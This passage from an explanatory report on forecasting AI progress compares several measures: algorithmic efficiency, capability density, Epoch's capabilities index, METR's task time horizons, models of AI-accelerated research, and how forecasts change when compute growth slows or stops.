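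None of these rates applies to the newest capabilities. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best available model on their benchmarks rose 3-fold to 18-fold a year. When they held cost fixed, the rate of progress on GPQA Diamond fell by about half, from 1.30 to 0.68 log-odds a year, but by less than a fifth on the other two benchmarks. Forecasters can use falling prices to predict when an existing capability will become affordable, but not when a new one will appear.

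### Capability per parameter

A model that performs as well as one twice its size costs roughly half as much to run. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, measure performance relative to size with "capability density", a model's effective size divided by its actual size. Effective size is the number of parameters that a reference model, trained on one trillion tokens, would need to get the same score. A model with 7 billion parameters that performs like a reference model with 14 billion has a density of 2.

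To find the effective size, the researchers trained small reference models of up to 0.8 billion parameters and fitted a scaling law for their loss on benchmark answers. A second curve, fitted to larger published models, converts loss into a score. Across 29 open models and five benchmarks, the highest density doubled about every 3.3 months, which is about a 12-fold increase per year. For instance, MiniCPM-2.4B, released four months after Mistral-7B, roughly matched its performance with 35% of the parameters.

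Tsinghua University, where much of the team works, attributes rising density to better architectures, training algorithms and data processing. But density also rises when a developer trains a model for longer. The reference model is always trained on one trillion tokens. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens uses 15 times as much compute as training it on one trillion, and the resulting improvement counts as higher density. The calculation also fails at high scores, as it does for compute equivalent gain. With only one trillion training tokens, the reference model's loss has a floor, and no number of parameters will let it match a model whose loss is below that floor.

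Xiao and colleagues found that distilled and pruned models were usually less dense than the models they were made from. This is some evidence against Byrnes's explanation for falling prices, but the comparison mostly predates the practice of training small models on the written reasoning of large ones.

Recent evidence suggests that the densing law holds for only some abilities. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested models on 1,400 factual questions, ranging from common knowledge to the work of little-known researchers. Nobody can deduce such facts, so a model has to store them, and earlier studies estimated that models can store about 2 to 4 bits per parameter. If factual knowledge followed the densing law, accuracy at a given model size would rise by about 1.3 percentage points a month. Across 100 open models, Li found a rise of 0.13 points, statistically indistinguishable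 from zero. Li accepts that the law holds for reasoning and following instructions. A density measured on reasoning tests will therefore overstate how far a developer can shrink a model that must also recall obscure facts.

A more practical version of the measure holds hardware constant instead of parameter count. Hugging Face's *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* reports that the top score among open models that run on a MacBook Pro rose from 10 to 47 on the Artificial Analysis index in 24 months.

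### Whether every improvement is an efficiency gain

Byrnes considers some important changes "not really quantifiable" as efficiency, such as training on human feedback, long reasoning, handling images and sound, and tool use. For example, training a text-only model on ten times as much text doesn't enable it to process images.

Defenders of the measure reply that any change that raises a benchmark score has an equivalent in compute. If a small model with feedback training matches a large one without it, the ratio of their training compute is the gain from feedback training. Ho and Berg have made such an estimate for reasoning, one of the items on Byrnes's list. This argument holds where the older method would reach the same score with more compute. It fails for questions about images, where a text-only model stays near chance. The calculation also gives a separate number for every benchmark.

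Multiplying such numbers can also overstate total progress, because each may measure a gain in something different. One critic of effective compute compares it to saying that a farm has increased its fruit harvest a thousandfold because it grew ten times as many apples one year, ten times as many oranges the next and ten times as many pears the year after.

The arithmetic is similar for models. Suppose ten times the training compute adds 10 points on each of three tests, of knowledge, mathematics and programming. Over three years, developers find three techniques, each of which adds 10 points on a different test. Each technique has a gain of 10 on its own test, and the product of the three gains is 1,000. But the combined gain is 10, because extra compute improves all three scores at once, so a developer using the original methods could match the final model on every test with ten times the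 compute.

Techniques aimed at a single task can overlap, as changes to architecture do. InstructGPT's gain of more than 3,900 for following instructions comes from multiplying a gain of 30 for fine-tuning on human demonstrations by a gain of 130 for reinforcement learning from human ratings, but Davidson and colleagues suspect that such techniques have diminishing returns.

Some gains do compound. A cheaper chip lowers the cost of every computation, and the Transformer still beats the LSTM on tasks that nobody was testing in 2017. A gain carries over to later years if the method still works at larger scales and helps with the abilities that people care about by then. Text filtering may stop working when models need more text than the filters leave, and training aimed at a particular benchmark may not help with the abilities that matter later.

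Instead of multiplying yearly gains, an analyst can compare the first and last methods directly on one set of tests. Tests that suit both are hard to find, because the models of 2020 would have scored close to zero on most of the problems that distinguish between today's models.

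## Measuring capability directly: indices and task length

A forecaster can also extrapolate capability directly, without measuring efficiency, by plotting models' scores against their release dates and extending the line. This requires no estimate of training compute and no older method for comparison, but it needs a scale that remains useful after individual benchmarks saturate. Forecasters mainly use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, and METR's time horizon, which grades tasks by how long they take people.

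### One score from many benchmarks

The method behind the index comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope s. The predicted score is

score = σ(s·(C − D))

where σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%, and the slope sets how quickly scores rise around that point. The researchers choose all the values of C, D and s together, so that the predictions come as close as possible to 1,324 actual scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

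The scores fix only the relative positions of models and benchmarks, so the researchers set the scale by giving WinoGrande, a common-sense benchmark, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, GPT-4.5 of 2.09 and GPT-5 of 2.65. The formula predicts that they score 83%, 89% and 93% on WinoGrande. On an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 3 and a slope of 4, it predicts 0.4%, 3% and 20%. The easy benchmark hardly separates the newer models and the hard one hardly separates the older ones, but models with scores on several benchmarks make it possible to place them all on one scale.

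The fit uses no information about dates or compute, yet the capability of the best models rises roughly linearly, by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67). A year's gain is about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Epoch AI's index uses the same approach with different units.

A single number cannot describe every model well. Anthropic's Claude models do better than their index scores predict on the programming test SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which involves images, while Google's Gemini models do better than predicted on GeoBench. The index also depends on which benchmarks it includes. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would make it count twice. The difficulty estimates for the newest benchmarks are probably too high, because few models have scored well on them yet.

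### Getting an efficiency estimate back out

The index can also yield a rate of algorithmic progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* assumes that

C = k·log F + b

where F is training compute, log is the natural logarithm, k is the number of units gained when log F rises by one, and b stands for the quality of the methods. The researchers first estimate k from families of models that Meta trained with the same recipe at different sizes. They then use this k to calculate b for every other model and measure how fast b rises. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k).

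Only three model families had enough data, with four models each. Their average k is 0.168, so ten times the compute adds 0.39 units. Among the most capable models, excluding distilled ones, b rose by 0.297 a year, which is equivalent to multiplying compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. Tracking the models with the highest b at each date, instead of the highest capability, gives a factor of 9.

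| Family that supplies k | k | Yearly gain, most capable models | Yearly gain, models with the highest b |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 5 (2 to 10) | 8 (6 to 10) |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 4 (1 to 10) | 4 (3 to 6) |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 20 (7 to 50) | 30 (20 to 40) |
| Average of the three | 0.168 | 6 | 9 |

The choice of model family affects the estimate more than the choice of calculation. A low k means that compute adds little capability, so better methods have to account for more of the improvement. With the average slope, better methods contribute about 0.30 of the 0.55 units a year and growth in compute the other 0.25. With the LLaMA 3.1 slope, which the researchers distrust but found no strong reason to exclude, methods contribute 0.40. Extending the capability line gives the same forecast in both cases, as long as compute keeps growing at its usual rate.

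In the formula, progress can raise b but not k. If a new method raised k from k1 to k2, its gain would be proportional to compute raised to the power k2/k1 − 1, just as the new-budget gain is proportional to compute raised to the power α2/α1 − 1 when a method changes the exponent of a scaling law from α1 to α2. Raising k by 10% would make the gain 2.5 times as large at 10^25 FLOP as at 10^21.

The calculation applies one k to every model, so it would miss a change in k. If the line became steeper, the calculation would count the extra points for large models as a rise in b, and so as new progress in methods. The researchers had too little data to test whether k changes. The slopes of the three families already range from 0.12 to 0.20 for no clear reason, so a real change of 10% would be indistinguishable from this variation.

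### The length of task a model can complete

METR introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then had models attempt the same tasks. Models succeed less often on tasks that take people longer. A model's time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which a curve fitted to the model's success rates falls to 50%. Human time serves as a measure of difficulty, so a model with a one-hour horizon may finish a one-hour task in minutes.

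Forecasters rely heavily on this measure. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the AI Futures Project has called it the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AI. The first three rates below come from Greenblatt (2025), *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, and the last comes from METR's latest update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

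| Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run average, as of August 2025 | 210 days | 3.3-fold |
| 2024 | 185 days | 3.9-fold |
| January to August 2025 | 135 days | 6.5-fold |
| Trend reported in November 2026 | 3.6 months | 10-fold |

The index and the time horizon largely agree. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found that the formula e^(3.69C − 4.58), where C is a model's index score, gives the model's time horizon in minutes fairly well (R² = 0.85). The formula gives about 4 minutes for GPT-4 and 3 hours for GPT-5. If the index rises by 0.55 units a year, the horizon grows 7.6-fold each year. Some forecasting models convert effective compute to time horizons in a similar way.

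The trend is more reliable than the horizon of any one model. METR treats the average time of successful human attempts as the exact length of a task. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis with realistic uncertainty in those times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. A systematic error in the human times could make all the horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter, but this would not affect the doubling time. The analysis could not rule out one bias that would. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people, those tasks look shorter than they are, and the horizons of recent models are too low.

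Long tasks are also scarce. In early 2026, METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was wide because the model could do most of the tasks. Kinniment and colleagues therefore added longer tasks, and public models reach horizons of up to 27 hours on them.

METR also tested models on work that is harder to grade. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A horizon measured on tasks with checkable answers may therefore be weak evidence of how well models can choose a research direction, which is part of what forecasters of automated research need to know.

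### Horizons inside companies

OpenAI and Google have started publishing data on how well their models do their employees' work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares these data with benchmark horizons at 80% success, which are shorter than those at 50%. Naam estimates each model's benchmark horizon from its score on Epoch's index. For the same models, the benchmark horizon is 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's.

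Naam also gives ratios of 133 and 177, based on an estimated benchmark horizon of 26.7 hours in September 2026. These ratios imply internal horizons of only about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. But the 26.7-hour estimate is for the best model from any developer, so these larger ratios partly compare different models.

Naam lists several objections from critics, including that some of the companies' tasks may be impossible. Suppose a model has a benchmark horizon of 100 hours at 50% success and 20 hours at 80%. If 15% of real tasks are impossible for reasons unrelated to their length, the model has to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. On a standard success curve, it can do that only for tasks of up to 4 hours, instead of 20. If 20% are impossible, the model can't reach 80% overall at any task length.

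Impossible tasks could thus explain much of the gap. They would not explain Naam's other finding, that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend predicts. In the example, both horizons grow at the same rate if the share of impossible tasks stays constant. Four months at one company is a short record, but slow growth would be a bigger problem for forecasters than a low starting point. At the current benchmark trend, a 33-fold gap is a delay of about a year and a half. If the horizon on real work grows more slowly than the benchmark horizon, that delay keeps getting longer.

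### How past forecasts did

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that most had predicted slower progress than occurred. The general public and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

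| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score, a programming test | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% success | 3 hours (most forecasters), 6 hours (Todd) | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

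Todd traces the errors to two causes. In early 2025, it was unclear whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so Todd often forecast a rate halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new trend held. Todd also reasoned incorrectly about percentages. On an S-shaped curve, going from 2% to 4% is about as large a step as going from 10% to 20%. A capability index prevents the second mistake because its formula includes the curve.

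*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* extended the trend in its index from September 2024, and its forecast for the following year was slightly too low. The paper deliberately chose the hardest date to forecast from, just before reasoning models appeared.

Forecasts based on the drivers of progress have predicted both too much progress and too little. Greenblatt saw reasonable arguments that a large expansion of reinforcement learning could bring 8-hour horizons by August 2025. That didn't happen, and the year's progress was only about 50% faster than the long-run average. But Claude Opus 4.6 passed 8 hours early in 2026, so a forecast based on those arguments would have been about half a year too early.

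In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra extrapolated the long-run trend to a horizon of somewhat under 20 hours by the end of the year, then raised the forecast to 24 hours because progress might have sped up. By March, Opus 4.6 had made this forecast look far too low, as Cotra explained in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). But in November, Kinniment and colleagues found a horizon of 27 hours, close to the original forecast. They used harder tasks, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that one noisy estimate near the top of a test's range is a poor reason to abandon a trend.

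Extrapolating an index also doesn't show what future models will be able to do. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a mathematics problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof, found by its AI, that solves one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow. Todd, who had put the chance of this by the end of 2027 at 7%, had not expected FrontierMath scores to rise so fast and had thought there might be a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having original insights.

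### Why progress at Anthropic sped up

To judge whether a steeper trend will last, a forecaster needs to know what caused it. The most detailed evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main figures.

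METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true ratio were 1.3 or 3. On Anthropic's version of Epoch's index, scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered the ratio to 1.4.

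METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speedup. It guesses that AI's contribution to research accounts for perhaps 80% of the current speedup, though other factors probably mattered more when it began in late 2025. Outsiders cannot check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

nostalgebraist (2026), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, offers another explanation. The industry's best scores on Epoch's index began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when reasoning models arrived. Broken down by company, that speedup came from OpenAI, and Anthropic's models show nothing similar at the time. Anthropic's own slope doubled about a year later. Each company therefore sped up once, by about the same factor. If AI assistance had added a second doubling to the one from reasoning training, the frontier should now be moving four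 times as fast as before 2024, and it isn't. nostalgebraist asks why Anthropic's speedup should not simply be large-scale reasoning training arriving late.

This would also explain why the speedup shrinks to 1.4 when METR includes other developers, since the baseline then already includes OpenAI's earlier speedup. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. nostalgebraist's account is simple and fits the public scores, but METR reached its view after seeing evidence that was unavailable to nostalgebraist.

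The public scores can be read a third way. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Anthropic's released models could show a single jump with Mythos, its largest model line, and no lasting change in pace. Mowshowitz thinks the unreleased models in METR's data rule this out. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) redraws METR's graph and finds that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits well. The current trend is 29 points a year, so the old one was about 15 and dprkay's would be about 25. Two years ahead, forecasts from the current trend and dprkay's differ by about 8 points, or half a year of progress at the old rate.

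Even saying that progress is twice as fast assumes that every point on the index represents the same amount of improvement. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has equal units the way a thermometer does. A scale that stretched the upper range less could rank every model in the same order and show no speedup. One defence of the index is that its points correspond roughly to equal multiples of training compute, but that holds only while k stays constant.

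The value of k also affects how much AI must be helping. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons that if the pace of total progress doubles while compute grows no faster, progress in methods must have sped up by more than a factor of 2, perhaps 2.5 to 3. Suppose compute grows 4-fold a year and methods improve 10-fold, so effective compute grows 40-fold. At double the pace, effective compute would grow 1,600-fold (40 × 40) a year. Because compute would still grow only 4-fold, methods would have to improve 400-fold.

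Cotra estimates that developing new methods 2 to 3 times as fast takes a 4- to 9-fold increase in researchers' effective labour, if labour and compute for experiments contribute equally. Because ideas get harder to find, Cotra raises this to about 10-fold, close to the 12-fold that Anthropic's staff informally report. But the index's trend alone can't show whether discovery has sped up. The index would rise twice as fast with no change in the pace of discovery if reasoning training had doubled the points gained from each tenfold increase in effective compute.

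Data from OpenAI add to the doubt. *Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026) argues that OpenAI's models are not far behind Anthropic's, so OpenAI's researchers should benefit similarly from AI. Their use of AI coding tools has risen about tenfold since July 2026, but the number of experiments per researcher has almost levelled off. A shortage of compute for experiments could produce the same pattern even if AI were helping a great deal.

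A sudden improvement in OpenAI's pre-training around March 2026 led to a similar dispute. gw (2026) suggests in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of ordinary research at once. gw doesn't claim to know this, but thinks METR should have considered it when analysing the jump. As in nostalgebraist's account, catching up after a delay can be mistaken for a lasting acceleration.

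The competing explanations lead to different forecasts. If AI assistance is the cause, better models should speed up research further and the slope should keep rising. If the cause is the late arrival of reasoning training, the new slope should hold until the gains from that training run out. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, accepts that AI has sped up research and that compute has not run short so far. But the speedup happened while training runs were still growing, so it doesn't show how much of the progress came from methods that work only at larger scales. Davidson thinks progress could be much slower without that growth, although METR's finding of no foreseeable bottlenecks is some evidence against this.

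## What each measure predicts when compute grows, slows or stops

Most of the measures give similar forecasts while training compute keeps growing at its usual pace. Their forecasts diverge when growth slows or stops, and the gap can be large.

### A constant rate and a frozen budget

Suppose developers adopt a method whose gain over its predecessor grows with training compute C as C^0.33, about as fast as the Transformer's gain over the LSTM, and nobody invents anything afterwards. If training compute grows 4.1-fold a year, the gain grows 4.1^0.33-fold, or 1.6-fold, a year. An analyst who compares each year's models with the old method sees efficiency rise steadily and extends the trend. The table compares the analyst's forecast for the next three years with what happens.

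| Growth in training compute | Efficiency growth, forecast | Efficiency growth, actual | Effective compute growth, forecast | Effective compute growth, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1-fold a year | 4.0 | 4.0 | 280 | 280 |
| 2-fold a year | 4.0 | 2.0 | 32 | 16 |
| None | 4.0 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 1.0 |

The forecast is exactly right as long as compute keeps growing at the same rate. If compute stops growing, the efficiency gain stops immediately, so the forecast is four times too high.

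When compute grows at a steady rate, analysts can't tell from the data whether efficiency rose with time or with compute. The logarithm of compute rises in a straight line over time, so both explanations fit equally well. Separating them requires a change in the growth rate of compute or a comparison of models trained at different scales in the same year.

In the example, the compute needed for a given score falls only once, when developers adopt the new method. In reality it has kept falling. Karpathy's nanochat outscored GPT-2 seven years later for a 600th of the cost, and cheaper hardware explains only part of that drop. New methods and better data must therefore account for some of the measured progress. If efficiency grows 3-fold a year and the effect of scale accounts for a factor of 1.6, the rest amounts to 1.9-fold a year. Three years of frozen compute would then bring about a 7-fold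 gain instead of a 27-fold one. Even 7-fold is too high if researchers need growing amounts of compute to find new methods.

### Forecasting while compute grows: the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project uses effective compute in the most detailed public forecast of AI research automation. Its model predicts when an "Automated Coder" will arrive, meaning an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The forecasters estimate how much effective compute this takes, then simulate the growth of training compute and software efficiency until effective compute reaches that level. In the simulation, software efficiency grows faster as AI takes over more of the research.

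Until August 2026, the project estimated the effective compute required for an Automated Coder only from METR's time horizon. In April 2026, the best models had a horizon of about 3 hours at 80% success. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, thought an Automated Coder would need a horizon of about a year, or 2,000 working hours, which is 9.4 doublings above the April level. If the horizon doubles every 4 months while effective compute grows tenfold a year, each doubling takes 2.15 times as much effective compute. The Automated Coder then needs about 1,300 times the effective compute of the April models, which takes 3.1 years at tenfold annual growth and 4.5 years at fivefold. Unlike a trend extrapolated by date, a forecast based on effective compute therefore adjusts when compute budgets change.

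The result depends heavily on the shape of the horizon trend. The AI Futures Project expects it to curve upwards, because an AI that outperforms people on tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon. If each doubling of the horizon in the example takes 10% less progress than the one before, measured by the logarithm of effective compute, the required increase in effective compute falls from 1,300-fold to about 120-fold. If each takes 10% more, it rises to about 65,000-fold. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticises this sensitivity, noting that the parameter controlling the curve could move the Automated Coder's arrival from 2028 to 2049. It offers a model with 8 parameters instead of 33.

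The forecasters' revisions show how much their forecasts depend on judgement. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median date moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 between January and April 2026, partly because the estimated doubling time fell from 5.5 months to 4. Kokotajlo also lowered the horizon that an Automated Coder would need from three years to one year, after a new model impressed him. With a constant 4-month doubling time, this change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

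In August 2026, the project added two other ways of setting the requirement, because nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon does. One is coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers, and the other is AI revenue. The forecasters once considered revenue a weak guide, because past technology booms levelled off and nobody knows how much revenue would indicate general intelligence.

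*Q2.5 2026 timelines update* prefers coding uplift, on the grounds that the value an Automated Coder would need is less uncertain for this measure. In a simplified version, it assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of 5 months and a target of 20. Uplift minus one then has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so uplift reaches the target in May 2028.

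This method moves much of the uncertainty to the starting value. A METR study of programmers found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low, while Anthropic's employees reported an average of 4. With the other two values unchanged, starting from 1.04 delays the Automated Coder to 2030, and starting from 4 brings it forward to autumn 2027. The simplified version also extends a trend through time, so, like a constant rate of efficiency growth, it would not account for a slowdown in compute.

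Time horizon, uplift and revenue gave similar dates in the full model, which the forecasters found somewhat encouraging. However, each measure only sets how much effective compute is required. The forecast of how fast effective compute grows comes from the same model in all three cases, so the agreement doesn't test whether software would keep improving if training budgets stopped growing. The model also assumes that data progress keeps pace with algorithmic progress, but Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, lengthened his own forecast in December 2025 partly because data might run short.

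Three months later, the model failed a different kind of test by underestimating how soon AI would speed up AI progress. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, take METR's assessment of Anthropic to mean that AI alone was speeding up progress there 1.7-fold. Even their most aggressive August forecast had put the probability of such a speedup by November below 4%.

They responded by trying several simple extrapolations and keeping only the simulated histories in which AI speeds up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026. Their target was a Superhuman AI Researcher, which would make human researchers unnecessary.

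| Method | Median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extending employees' reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI performs | Late 2027 |
| Extending AI's skill at choosing research directions | July or September 2027 |
| Keeping only the simulations that match the 1.7-fold speedup | February 2027 |

The February date comes from the small fraction of simulations that produced a speedup that was very unlikely under the model. Lifland and colleagues got a later date when they also required a plausible 1.2-fold speedup for May 2026. The filter also depends on METR having attributed the acceleration correctly. If Anthropic's progress sped up because large-scale reasoning training arrived late, as nostalgebraist suggests, the filter keeps simulations with too much automation.

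### When compute growth slows

Whitfill and colleagues derive what a slowdown in compute would do to the time horizon. They combine the formula Y = F(A·C), in which the horizon Y depends on training compute C and the efficiency multiplier A, with a standard economic model of how research produces ideas:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β)·E^λ

Here E is the compute that researchers use for experiments, λ describes how much extra experiments speed up discovery, and β describes how much harder new ideas become to find as methods improve. Dividing both sides by A shows that efficiency grows at a rate proportional to E^λ/A^β. That rate can stay constant only if A^β grows as fast as E^λ, so in the long run

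growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of E

Growth in the horizon then follows from the growth of both kinds of compute. If training and experimental compute grow at the same rate g,

growth rate of Y = ε·(1 + λ/β)·g

where ε is the percentage rise in the horizon from 1% more training compute. Whitfill and colleagues estimate ε at 0.454. For λ/β they cite an estimate of about 0.95 for OpenAI from Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. With these values, fourfold yearly growth in compute makes the horizon grow 3.4-fold a year, close to the 3.3-fold that METR observed from 2019 to 2025. If compute grows only twofold a year, the horizon grows 1.8-fold, and its doubling time lengthens from 7 months to about 14.

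The formula gives proportional growth only if ε is the same at every scale. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members use the same methods but different amounts of compute. They estimated most of the horizons from benchmark scores. A common slope explained 91% of the variation within the families, and 95% after a correction for models trained on too much or too little text for their size. But two families are weak evidence, and the curves levelled off somewhat at the largest sizes.

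The forecast uses OpenAI's projections of its spending on compute up to 2030, which imply that compute will grow at about its historical rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. It predicts that models will reach a one-month time horizon at 50% success in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. At 80% success, the delay is seven years. Delays are longer for harder milestones because more of the progress towards them has to happen after compute growth slows.

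When Whitfill and colleagues let ε fall with scale, as their data weakly suggest, the delay for a one-week horizon at 50% success rose from two years to seven. When they added human researchers to the model, halving the growth rate of compute cut the growth rate of the horizon by about 45% instead of 50%, provided the number of researchers kept growing.

METR's time horizon paper, now titled *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), predicted a milder effect, in which limits on compute would slow horizon growth somewhat but developers would partly compensate by investing more in algorithms. In Whitfill and colleagues' main model, such investment helps only if it buys more compute for experiments.

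Long-range forecasts are very sensitive to such differences in the growth rate. OpenAI's o1 had a horizon of 39 minutes, and METR calculated that eight doublings at 218 days each would give models a one-month horizon in 4.8 years. Halving the growth rate would double that to 9.6 years, whereas if the estimate of o1's horizon were off by a factor of two, the date would shift by only seven months.

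The proportional rule has not held since then. In November 2026, METR reported a trend of tenfold growth a year, nearly twice the old rate on a logarithmic scale. Strict proportionality would have required compute growth to rise from fourfold to about fourteenfold a year. METR also found that training compute did not cause Anthropic's speedup. That finding covers only one company and leaves out compute for experiments, but it suggests that better training techniques or research done by AI can raise the growth rate without a matching rise in compute.

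The forecast dates also need updating. A horizon of one working month is less than three doublings from 27 hours, and the current trend would reach it around September 2027. That is before the slowdown in OpenAI's projections begins, so any delay would affect longer horizons instead.

### How much compute new methods take to find

Whitfill and colleagues assume that compute for experiments limits the search for new methods. One way to test this is to look at how much compute past discoveries needed. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which were among the best open models of their time. For each innovation, Barnett adds up the compute for all the experiments in the original paper and records the speed of the hardware.

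The compute used to develop algorithmic innovations varies widely. The experiments in the Transformer paper took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP and those for FlashAttention about 6 × 10^20. A quarter of the innovations took almost none, because they perform the same mathematics more efficiently and can be tested without a full training run. About half would still have been possible if a regulator had limited researchers to the compute used to train GPT-2, or to eight H100 chips. For innovations that took a significant amount of compute, the total rose 2.5-fold a year, more slowly than the compute of the largest training runs.

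This suggests that discoveries depend on compute less strictly than in Whitfill and colleagues' model. Barnett adds that researchers with limited compute would probably waste less of it, by running smaller experiments and stopping unpromising ones earlier. But the totals leave out failed ideas, earlier work that each paper built on, and later tests at larger scales, which may use the most compute. In his survey for Epoch AI, Ho quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale".

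Counting innovations also gives each one equal weight. Half of the innovations might bring far more or far less than half of the total gain, and Barnett leaves measuring their gains to future work. A method that takes little compute to discover may also bring little gain until someone uses it in a large training run. Developing the Transformer took far less compute than training GPT-2, but its gain over the LSTM more than doubles between 10^21 and 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. A limit on compute can therefore remove much of the gain from a discovery even if researchers can still make it.

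### When compute stays fixed: the software intelligence explosion

The hardest case for any measure is a software intelligence explosion, because the supply of chips would stay about the same. Whether this can happen depends on how quickly further improvements become harder to find. Forecasters describe this with a parameter r, which Davidson defines as

r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research input

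If r is 1, doubling the total research effort so far doubles efficiency. If r is 2, it quadruples efficiency.

In the simplest models, the threshold for an explosion is r = 1. Suppose AI does all the research, and doubling software efficiency doubles the amount of research the same chips can do. With r = 1.2, each doubling of efficiency takes 11% less time than the last, so progress accelerates until it reaches some other limit. With r = 0.8, each doubling takes 19% longer than the last, so progress slows down.

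Published estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. Scale-dependent gains make these estimates too high, because past efficiency growth came partly from larger training runs, which would not be available with fixed compute. Davidson illustrates this with invented numbers for a mixture-of-experts design whose gain is 1.1 at 10^20 FLOP and 4 at 10^25. If researchers discover the design while training runs are small and then scale up, the recorded improvement is large. During an explosion, they would have to use each discovery at roughly the scale at which they found it.

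How much this matters depends on the measured rate of progress. The next table assumes that research input grows 2.2-fold a year (an invented figure) and that growth in training compute contributes a factor of 1.6 to the yearly efficiency gain, as in the frozen-budget example.

| Measured efficiency growth per year | r before correction | r after removing the effect of scale |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1.4 | 0.8 |
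| 10-fold | 2.9 | 2.3 |

If measured progress is 3-fold a year, the correction changes the predicted outcome from an explosion to a slowdown. At 10-fold a year, r stays well above the threshold with or without the correction.

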